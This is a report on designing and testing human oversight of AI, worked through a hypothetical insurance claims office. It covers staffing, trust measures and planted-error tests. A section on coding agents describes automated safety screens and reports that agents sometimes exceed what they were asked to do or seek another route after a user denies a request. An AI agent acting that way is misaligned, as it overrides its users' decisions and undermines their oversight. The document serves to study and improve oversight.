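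The researchers arrived at the properties through discussion and illustrated them with two scenarios, AI-based hiring and automated cars, so there is no evidence yet that systems with these properties do less harm. They also accept that moral boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about them.

### Who watches what

No single person in the claims office could meet all these conditions for the whole system. A handler knows her files but can't see trends, and an analyst who sees trends can't rewrite a letter before it goes out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for dividing the work.

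Its task layer consists of the work itself, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer consists of the people who watch over that work, with their own goals, tools and rules. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight changes individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for problems across many cases and changes the system or the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

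The claims office could assign the roles like this:

| Oversight | Role | What she watches | What she may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Claims handler | The files that reach her | Correct facts, reverse a proposal, ask a colleague |
| Real-time | Duty team leader | The payment run, the queue and refusals by type of claim | Cancel payments, halt the run, suspend the model for a type of claim |
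| Systemic | Claims quality analyst | Audits, reversals and appeals over several weeks | Order an extra audit, send a type of claim back to full review |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Refusal letters, complaints and logs | Block a use of the model until the office fixes a breach |

One person can hold more than one of these roles. A handler who corrects a claim, for example, is both doing the task and overseeing it. The head of claims provides the staff, and the executive who is responsible for complaints settles disputes between people in different roles.

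In every kind of oversight, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Suppose refusals of storm claims double in a week. The duty team leader can respond only if the figures reach her in time and she notices the change among everything else on her screen. She also has to interpret it correctly, since the cause could be a fault in the model or a storm that hit many people without storm cover. She could probably identify the cause by reading 20 of the files, which would take about five hours if they are as complicated as water damage claims.

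If she finds a fault, she needs the authority to suspend the model for storm claims and enough handlers to process them by hand. Gaube and colleagues call these two requirements capability and feasibility. Without the handlers, suspending the model would leave policyholders waiting, so she might reasonably keep a faulty model running.

Gaube and colleagues turned the architecture into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is a good reason for the office to have one duty team leader at a time. The trials tested whether the template was workable and useful, so they can't show that it reduces harm.

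### How many people the office needs

Reviewing the 4,000 medium- and high-risk claims takes 400 hours a month at six minutes each. A full-time handler works about 150 hours a month. If leave, phone calls, appeals and training take up 50 of them, the office needs four handlers for review.

Now suppose that the volume doubles to 20,000 claims but the number of staff stays the same. The list for review grows to 8,000 claims, which leaves three minutes for each. If handlers then catch only 30% of the errors, the office makes 1,014 wrong decisions a month. It would do better to keep six minutes for each review and review fewer claims.

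| Response to 20,000 claims a month | Review hours | Minutes per claim | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the reviewers | 800 | 6 | 690 |
| Keep four reviewers and review only the riskiest 4,000 claims | 400 | 6 | 809 |
| Keep four reviewers and rush all 8,000 claims | 400 | 3 | 1,014 |
| Review nothing | 0 | – | 1,200 |

Rushing would be better only if handlers still caught about half of the errors in half the time. The 30% figure is invented, so the office should measure what share of errors its own handlers catch when given three minutes. The only items it can drop from the list are proposed payments, because refusals have to wait for a handler.

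The office should settle this rule before a flood arrives. Otherwise each handler will decide how to get through the queue, and most will probably read faster. Under the rule, the team leader removes the least risky payments from the list, and nobody cuts the time allowed for each case. If refusals still pile up, the head of claims has to find more staff or tell policyholders that they will wait longer.

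Four handlers may be too few even in an ordinary month, because water-damage claims take much longer to review than the six-minute average. If the 4,000 claims consist of all 2,600 water-damage claims and 1,400 windscreen claims, reviewing them takes about 700 hours, which is enough work for seven people.

The stop function also needs staff. A week has 168 hours, so having a team leader on duty at all times would take at least five people working 37.5 hours each. The insurer could avoid most of that cost by making payments only during office hours.

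### Training and the right to disagree

Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows people the system's errors before they have to catch them in real work. In the claims office, this training would use old claims that the model got wrong and explain how each error could have been spotted. Team leaders should also practise halting the payment run. Two hours of training a month for each of four handlers would take 2% of the review time.

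*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on job design, adds that the work should be stimulating and meaningful and leave people some autonomy. The office could mix review with phone calls and site visits so that nobody reads proposals all day. This advice fits the evidence that people who passively monitor a system lose attention, although the workshops can't show that more interesting work helps people catch more errors.

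Handlers also need to be able to disagree with the model without taking on an extra burden. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can justify changing it. But having to explain their decisions can also make people more careful. The office could get some of that benefit by asking handlers to explain a random sample of their decisions, including both approvals and reversals.

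The same protection should cover a team leader who halts a payment run that turns out to be fine. The office loses perhaps an hour because of her mistake. If her manager reprimands her, she may let wrong payments go out next time while she waits to be certain.

### Blame without power

When something goes wrong, the person nearest to the machine often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of an operator who had little control.

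One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another reading, which was wrong. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless reported human error as the main cause.

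Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it. She sees the same risk for the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. When Elish was writing, the driver faced possible manslaughter charges.

After a flood, a claims handler with three minutes per file could easily sign a wrong refusal. When the family complains, a manager could point to her signature. If the log records only the signature, she will appear to be responsible. The log should also record how long she had, which documents she could see, and who turned down the request for more staff.

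This doesn't excuse a handler who had the file, the time and the authority but approved the refusal without reading it. The office can tell the two cases apart by using Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority.

### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Even people with full authority stop paying attention if a system asks for their approval too often. Some of the best evidence of this approval fatigue comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of them ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

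A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

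The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that prompts work badly. Claims handlers also encounter errors far more often, in 8% to 30% of the claims they review, so we can't use the 13.6% to predict what they would catch. The decline over a session is still a good reason to limit how long a handler reviews without a break.

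Prompts can also fail because they don't contain enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short command that runs a script looks routine, whatever the script contains.

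The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% cut in prompts from letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. This works only if someone has set the sandbox's boundary correctly. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it widens what the agent may do, often without the user noticing.

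Another remedy is batching, where the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Users may think harder about plans, or they may have more preferences about how to do a job than about single commands. Batching also makes a careless approval riskier, because it covers every step.

Limits on scope reduce the damage that a careless approval can do, even if people don't become more careful. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. When they were then offered narrower permissions, such as sending emails only to addresses at one company, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts, though the sample was small.

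Limits can't stop every unwanted action. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Agents may also try to get the same result another way after a user denies a request. The claims office should therefore apply its £400 limit to each claim as well as to each payment, or software could settle a £1,000 bill in three smaller payments.

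Automated screening replaces most user approvals with a check by another model. In Anthropic's version, that model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick filter clears most actions, and a slower check examines the rest. If the screen blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

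This screen blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screen correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

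*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to judge both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way, and that little is known about whether people who check one carefully also check the other. In the claims office, the decision on a claim is similarly separate from the steps that lead to it. A handler shouldn't have to approve each document the model opens, because that would use up attention she needs for the refusal.

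All four remedies suit payments better than refusals. The office can let small payments through without approval, list larger ones with the unusual ones at the top, cap the amounts, and have software look for duplicate bills. For refusals, software could check that the clause cited in the letter is in the policy, but a handler should still decide each one separately. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The refusal screen could include a line saying when the letter will go out and that the office can't recall it afterwards.

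## Measuring whether people rely on the system appropriately

A handler with the right documents, enough time and the authority to pay can still follow the model when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. To find out how often this happens, the office could ask handlers how much they trust the model, or it could record what they do with its proposals. Researchers mostly use questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it this way.

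### Asking people how much they trust the model

The most common questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Others average the trust and distrust ratings separately.

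A single average makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that two separate scores fitted the answers better than one. Suppose a handler finds the model dependable but is also suspicious of it, and gives every statement a 6. Once the distrust statements are reverse-scored, her average is 4.3, almost the same as that of a colleague who has no opinion and gives every statement a 4.

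In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the same two groups of statements, except that "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. Reversing that rating treats wariness as a lack of trust, although the office wants its reviewers to be wary. Handlers will also probably rate "I am familiar with the system" higher as they gain experience, whatever they think of the model. Researchers often change the wording, for example from "the system" to "the artificial intelligence", and rarely check whether the scale still measures the same thing.

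Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during work, so McGrath and colleagues developed a three-question version. They first tested the full scale on 270 people who read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. Average trust in the medical app was 4.7 when the description showed it performing well and 2.7 when it showed it performing badly. The short version gave similar results in two later studies. Scores on both versions predicted whether people said they would rely on the AI, but the researchers did not measure what people actually did.

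Other scales divide trust into parts. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes one with 19 items in five groups: reliability and competence, familiarity, trust, understanding, and the developers' intentions. Researchers can score each group separately or combine all 19 items. Separate scores would be more useful to the claims office. If handlers thought the model competent but couldn't understand its proposals, a designer could see from the separate scores what to fix first, whereas a combined score would hide the problem.

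The same review describes a scale on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way. A similar question would suit the claims office because it could check the answers against the model's actual accuracy, which it can't do with ratings on a seven-point scale. If a handler thinks the model is right on 95% of water-damage claims, the office can compare her estimate with the true figure of 80%.

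### Recording what people do

Behavioural measures are based on people's decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used such measures. Eight reported agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Eight reported switching, how often people who first disagreed with the AI changed their answer to match it.

For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

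weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a handler values a ruined carpet at £1,000, the model suggests £1,400, and she settles on £1,300. She has moved £300 of the £400 towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. The formula is undefined if her first estimate already matches the advice. It would also give 0.75 if she had moved away from the advice and lowered her estimate to £700, so the office should also record the direction of each change.

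None of these measures depends on whether the AI was right. A handler who approves every proposal without reading it scores 100% for agreement.

### How well attitudes predict behaviour

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the AI and how often they followed its advice, so differences in trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

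Even the overall correlation of 0.425 may exaggerate the connection between trusting the AI and following it. The study divided participants into groups that saw different explanations or none, and within each group, people who trusted the AI more tended to follow it less. The correlations were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, although the −0.17 could be due to chance. The overall correlation can still be positive if some groups both trusted the AI more and followed it more than others did. A manager therefore can't use the 0.425 to predict which of two handlers looking at the same screen will follow the AI more often.

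A person's general tendency to trust is no better a guide to reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which it did not predict reliance, so after each decision its participants report how much they trust the AI. Repeated questions could show whether a handler's trust falls after an absurd proposal, but not whether she then follows the model's proposals less often.

### Two rates instead of one score

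In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take account of whether the person or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

Suppose handlers decide 200 difficult old claims, first alone and then with the model's proposal. The figures are invented.

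| First answers | Claims | After seeing the proposal | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | Handlers keep their answer | 110 |
| Only the model right | 60 | Handlers switch on 45 | 45 |
| Only the handlers right | 20 | Handlers hold firm on 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Handlers keep their answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Alone, the handlers get 65% of claims right and the model gets 85%. Together they get 81.5%, but would have reached 95% if the handlers had always chosen correctly between the two answers.

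Now suppose these handlers had only filled in a questionnaire, and their average trust was 5.5 out of 7. The manager might decide that this was too high and warn them about the model's errors, or she might be pleased and encourage them to trust it even more. Here is what could happen:

| What the handlers do | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 75% | 40% | 81.5% |
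| Trust the model less | 50% | 70% | 77% |
| Follow the model every time | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Get better at spotting its errors | 75% | 90% | 86.5% |

The warning makes the results worse because the handlers make 15 fewer good switches and only six more correct refusals to switch. Following the model every time improves the results but makes the review pointless. The handlers can exceed the model's accuracy only by getting better at judging when it is wrong, and a questionnaire about general trust can't measure that ability.

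The two rates should be read with the number of cases behind them. Earlier, the office required handlers on water-damage claims to keep 80% of their right answers and to switch on 50% of their wrong ones. Handlers who only just met both limits on these 200 claims would get 78% right, well below the model alone. To beat the model while keeping 80% of their right answers, they would have to switch on at least 45 of the 60 claims where only the model was right. Meeting both limits therefore doesn't ensure that review improves the decisions.

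A rate can also be imprecise because it is based on very few cases. The handlers' relative self-reliance comes from only 20 claims, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

### What counts as over-reliance

Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took Schemmer's approach. Another ten used what the review calls the traditional view, checking only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final decisions. The other two studies sorted every combination of first answer, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

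These differences can change the result considerably. The handlers in the example gave up a right answer on 12 claims, which is 60% of the 20 claims where only they were right. One formula for over-reliance in the review would divide those 12 by all 80 initial disagreements, giving 15%. The traditional view also counts the 10 claims where the handlers and the model made the same mistake, giving 22 of the 30 claims the model got wrong, or 73%. A contract that limits "over-reliance" to 20% therefore has to specify the calculation.

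Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on standard measures, and they point out how little the existing studies resemble ordinary work. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, seven simulated the AI, and most measured reliance in a single session. An insurer could reasonably use the studies' formulas, but it should not treat their results as targets for its own staff.

### When people and AI do better together

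Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what has to happen for people with AI to beat both the people alone and the AI alone. A person, an AI and their final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. If people never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with, only the disagreements matter. Two conditions then decide the result:

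- To beat the AI, people must be right more often than wrong when they override it.
- To beat the people alone, the AI must be right more often than wrong when they switch to its answer.

In the 200 claims, handlers switched to the model's answer 57 times and were right to do so 45 times, so they did better than they would have alone. But they overrode the model 23 times and were right only eight times. As a result, they made 163 correct decisions, seven fewer than the model's 170.

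Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The first two columns below are calculated from the counts in their paper.

| Study | Switched when only the AI was right | Held firm when only they were right | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 16% | 91% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
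| Heart traces | 41% | 86% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 37% | 85% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 34% | 85% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 34% | 78% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 64% | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 90% | 79% | 78% | 88% |

In the last three studies, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. In all three, clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which fits the pattern in the meta-analyses of people working with AI.

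Campagner and colleagues describe the other four results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians followed the AI too little. For every right answer they gave up in those studies, clinicians kept about six to eleven wrong ones when the AI was right. A stronger AI also makes the first condition harder to meet, because there are more cases where only the AI is right and overriding it is a mistake.

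The study designs may have contributed, since the clinicians had already committed to a diagnosis and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues made the opposite mistake and often followed wrong suggestions. An office therefore has to find out whether its own handlers rely on the system too little or too much before it tries to correct them.

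### Collecting the data in live work

Calculating the two rates requires the person's own answer before she sees the advice, and a reliable way to establish which answer was right. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review had participants answer first. An office usually has neither, because the system's proposal appears as soon as a handler opens the file, and nobody reinvestigates most claims.

The office could collect both for a sample. If handlers already decide 100 claims a month without the model, to keep up their skills, the office only has to show them the model's proposal afterwards and record whether they change their minds. An experienced colleague can then work out the right answers without seeing the proposal or the handler's decision, since seeing them may lead her to repeat their mistakes. Appeals are a poor substitute for this review, because many mistakes never lead to one.

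Most ordinary claims would reveal little, since the model gets only about six in 100 wrong. Water-damage claims are more informative because the model gets about 20 in 100 wrong. If handlers alone are right on 75% of the claims the model gets wrong, each hundred water-damage claims provides about 15 tests of whether handlers keep a correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. A year of such samples would give the office about 180 cases, enough to measure a relative self-reliance of 80% to within about six percentage points.

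However, asking handlers for a first answer may change how they behave. A handler who has to write down an answer may read more carefully than usual, or defend that answer out of pride. The office should compare how often handlers override the model in the sample and in ordinary review. If the rates differ widely, the sample doesn't represent the handlers' normal work.

The office can also learn something from ordinary files:

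- **Overrides by type of claim:** If handlers override the model as often on windscreens as on water damage, they probably aren't distinguishing between claims where it is reliable and claims where it isn't.
- **Audits of overrides:** When a handler accepts a proposal, the result is the same as without review. The office can therefore find out whether review beats the model by checking only the overrides. If 82 out of 100 randomly chosen overrides turn out to be right, review is clearly helping, although the audit can't show how many errors handlers missed.

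These methods work for "pay" or "refuse" decisions because each claim has a right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often has no right answer. If the model drafts a refusal letter, the office could check whether handlers corrected a wrong date or policy clause, but it would need another way to judge whether they improved the tone.

### What helps people rely on AI appropriately

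Seven of the reviewed studies found that an intervention, or a feature of the task or the people, improved appropriate reliance, five found that one made it worse, and six found no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis report the direction of these effects but not their size, so an office can use these findings to choose what to test but can't predict how much appropriate reliance will improve.

**Forced first answers**, where people must answer before they see the model's advice, are among the more promising methods. They are a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Both cognitive forcing and second opinions had a positive effect in the review. But the clinical studies suggest that people who have committed to an answer may hold on to it too firmly, so the office should check that handlers still switch when the model is right.

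Explanations that set out a logical deduction helped, while those that showed similar examples or highlighted important features had no effect. The review also cites studies in which explanations increased over-reliance. Campagner and colleagues recommend using explanations to show how reliable an output is or to present an alternative. For example, the screen could show a proposal to refuse a water-damage claim alongside the strongest evidence for paying it.

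**Showing uncertainty** had no effect on appropriate reliance in the review, but some participants in *Show me the evidence* said they used the sources of uncertainty to decide when to trust the AI less. People can find a display helpful even if it doesn't improve their decisions, so the office would need to measure both rates with and without it.

Feedback may also help, as the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues tentatively suggested. The office can show its handlers the correct answers from the audited claims.

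People also seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. One study in the review found that they relied less on wrong advice when the right answer was worth more to them or took less effort to reach. The office could make checking easier by opening the relevant policy clause and the photographs beside each proposal. Training should include cases where the model was right and the handler was wrong, not only the model's mistakes, because a poor impression of the AI was one of the factors that worsened reliance.

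### Rating what is known about a system

People can't match their trust to a system's trustworthiness if nobody has measured that trustworthiness on their task. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to summarise what is known about it. An expert rates a system for a particular task from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive) in five categories: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A system receives a level only if it meets every criterion for that level.

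The performance rating reflects how well someone has measured the system, not how good it is. In one example, a model for detecting earthquake waves gets level 3 because its developers know it finds about 80% of them, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, gets only level 2 for answering an analyst's questions about nuclear science because the available tests covered science more generally. It reaches level 3 only for usability.

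The claims model could reach level 3 for performance if the office measured its error rate on each type of claim and gave a margin of error. Level 4 also requires measuring how well handlers do with the model, so the office would need something like the 200-claim test. The ratings would help a manager compare two suppliers, but a handler deciding whether a pipe burst or leaked needs more specific information. Steinmetz and colleagues report no test of whether people who see the ratings rely on AI more appropriately.

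### Correcting misplaced trust as it happens

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that tries to detect misplaced trust during a conversation. It estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how trustworthy it is and how much the user trusts it. The second estimate is based mainly on whether she accepts its answers. If her trust exceeds the chatbot's trustworthiness by more than a small threshold, it displays a warning to check the output. If her trust is too low, it displays a message that the system generally performs well and that she can rely on it.

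Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. Without telling them, an observer introduced flaws and corrections and judged how each affected the chatbot's trustworthiness.

The first estimate of trustworthiness was 0.925, taken from the underlying model's score on a general test. Users' initial trust ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the system classified all 15 as trusting it too little before it had answered any questions. The claims office would make the same mistake if it responded to a handler's doubts about the model on water damage by citing its overall accuracy of 94%.

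The system detected misplaced trust in 103 of the 144 steps. Claims handlers who saw warnings at that rate, on about seven files out of ten, would soon stop reading them. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for the legal tasks, but those tasks triggered the fewest alerts because the gaps between the two estimates were smaller.

When users trusted the chatbot too much, the standard warning alone had little effect, and their estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Corrections to the chatbot's answers reduced this excess trust in all six cases, while explanations that added background reduced it in only one of four.

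The gap can close without any change in the user, because the system counts each correction as evidence that the chatbot has become more trustworthy. A smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that corrections taught people to be more careful. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose. The observer also chose when to intervene, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that the interventions caused the changes.

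They recommend that the next version start from evidence about the task at hand, or make no judgement about trust until it has enough evidence. In the claims office, the system would then send no message about a handler's trust until she had decided enough audited claims of one type to show a pattern.

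## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Handlers who judge old claims well in an exercise may read less carefully during normal work. To find out what share of the model's errors they catch on the job, the office has to slip known errors into their files and count how many they correct.

### Why a reviewer's presence and override rate prove little

Organisations often cite the presence of a human reviewer as evidence that a system is safe. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing. They advise anyone who reads that a system has a "human in the loop" to ask what effect that person has on decisions and whether any research demonstrates that effect.

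*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes reviewers who had little effect. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff formally reviewed automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Management prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without checking them properly.

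Overrides are easy to count, but the same rate can describe very different reviewers. Here are two invented offices:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals that handlers corrected | 9 | 15 |
| Right proposals that handlers changed | 11 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 15% |

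The first office has a good model and attentive handlers. In the second, handlers miss 85 errors. A manager who sees only the 2% figure can't tell whether her office is like the first or the second.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

The UK's data protection regulator suggests "mystery shopping" in the ICO's *Human review*, with deliberately misleading information as a check that reviewers' input is meaningful. In the claims office, a test could go like this:

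1. Someone who doesn't own the requirement picks closed claims that the model got wrong, covering several kinds of error. Two experienced colleagues confirm the right answers.
2. She adds these claims to the normal queue at a rate that hardly changes the share of wrong proposals.
3. Handlers know that the office runs such tests, but not when, or which files are involved.
4. The software blocks any payment or letter from a planted file.
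5. The office records how many planted errors handlers correct, how many right proposals they change, and how long each file takes.
6. It repeats the test in a busy week and compares the results.

The office needs to plant only incorrect proposals, because ordinary work already contains plenty of correct ones. A colleague can count false overrides by checking whether the proposals that handlers changed were originally correct.

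Handlers review 12,000 medium- and high-risk claims a quarter, of which the model gets 13.5% wrong. Adding 100 planted errors would raise the error rate to about 14.2%, which nobody would notice. If the tester instead handed out 200 files, half of them wrong, handlers would soon notice the unusual error rate and read more carefully.

The error rate matters because people find rare errors harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people miss a larger share of signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, and that they check a system less as it fails less often. A realistic test of very reliable automation must therefore keep errors rare, which makes it slow. If only 1% of files contained an error, handlers would have to read 30,000 files to encounter 300 errors.

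A simple count of missed errors may not show all the damage done in the busy week. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of these, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not change that share but seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The claims office should therefore also record how much money each missed error would have cost and who would have lost it.

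### A planted-error test with programmers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran such a test with 36 programmers, who each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

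The programmers caught 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking handlers whether they are sure would be a poor substitute for a test. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people who checked an AI's answers through online research became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

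Detection ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. A tester could make the same team look good or bad by choosing different errors, so the claims office should draw its planted errors from the model's real mistakes, in roughly their usual proportions.

Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that reading more slowly helps programmers catch more defects. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing when they caught the defect, so careful reading could look like inactivity in a log of clicks and keystrokes.

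Visible failures seemed to make programmers more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure. Still, the office should scatter its planted errors and avoid placing them just after the model has visibly failed.

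Detection also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. The improvement may have come from the feedback, from practice, or from realising that the code contained hidden defects. A claims team's second test may likewise overstate how well the team catches errors in its ordinary work.

### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose the detection rate rises after a manager warns everyone about wrong refusals. The handlers may have become better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, or they may be changing more proposals of both kinds. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes errors from correct outputs, and bias is how much evidence she wants before she calls something an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people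 who oversee AI.

The usual formulas convert each rate into a *z* score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle:

sensitivity = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

bias = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-override rate)]

A detection rate of 60% has a *z* score of 0.25, and a false-override rate of 2% has a *z* score of −2.05, so sensitivity is 2.3 and bias is 0.9. A higher bias means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

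| Handlers | Detection rate | False-override rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to override | 40% | 0.5% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Just meeting the requirement | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Quick to override | 77% | 6% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Better at spotting errors | 77% | 2% | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The first three teams are equally good at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and a warning or a new bonus scheme might make one team review like another. Matching the team in the last row probably takes better documents, more time or training on the model's mistakes. The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong proposals follows two bell curves of equal width. Real claims may not fit that assumption, so the office should also report the two original rates.

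### How many errors to plant

Suppose handlers catch 66 of 100 planted errors. This doesn't establish that the office meets the required 60%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 75%. A team that catches 58% of errors in the long run could score 66% by chance.

If handlers catch 198 of 300 errors, the proportion is the same, but the interval narrows to between about 60.5% and 71%, all of it above 60%. The office could collect 300 errors from three quarterly tests, as long as the model and the team don't change much in the meantime.

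A good team is also less likely to fail a bigger test. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 69, a team needs to catch about 75% of errors on average to be fairly sure of passing. With 300 errors, a pass mark of 195 is about as strict, but a team that catches 69% on average would pass more than nine times in ten.

These calculations treat every planted error as an independent trial. If 30 of them involve the same misread policy clause, a handler who doesn't know the clause will miss all 30, and the interval will be too narrow.

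The test is too small to measure individual handlers precisely. If four handlers split 100 errors, each sees about 25. For a handler who catches 15 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 41% to 77%, so a manager's ranking of the handlers would mostly reflect chance.

### Experiments with wrong advice

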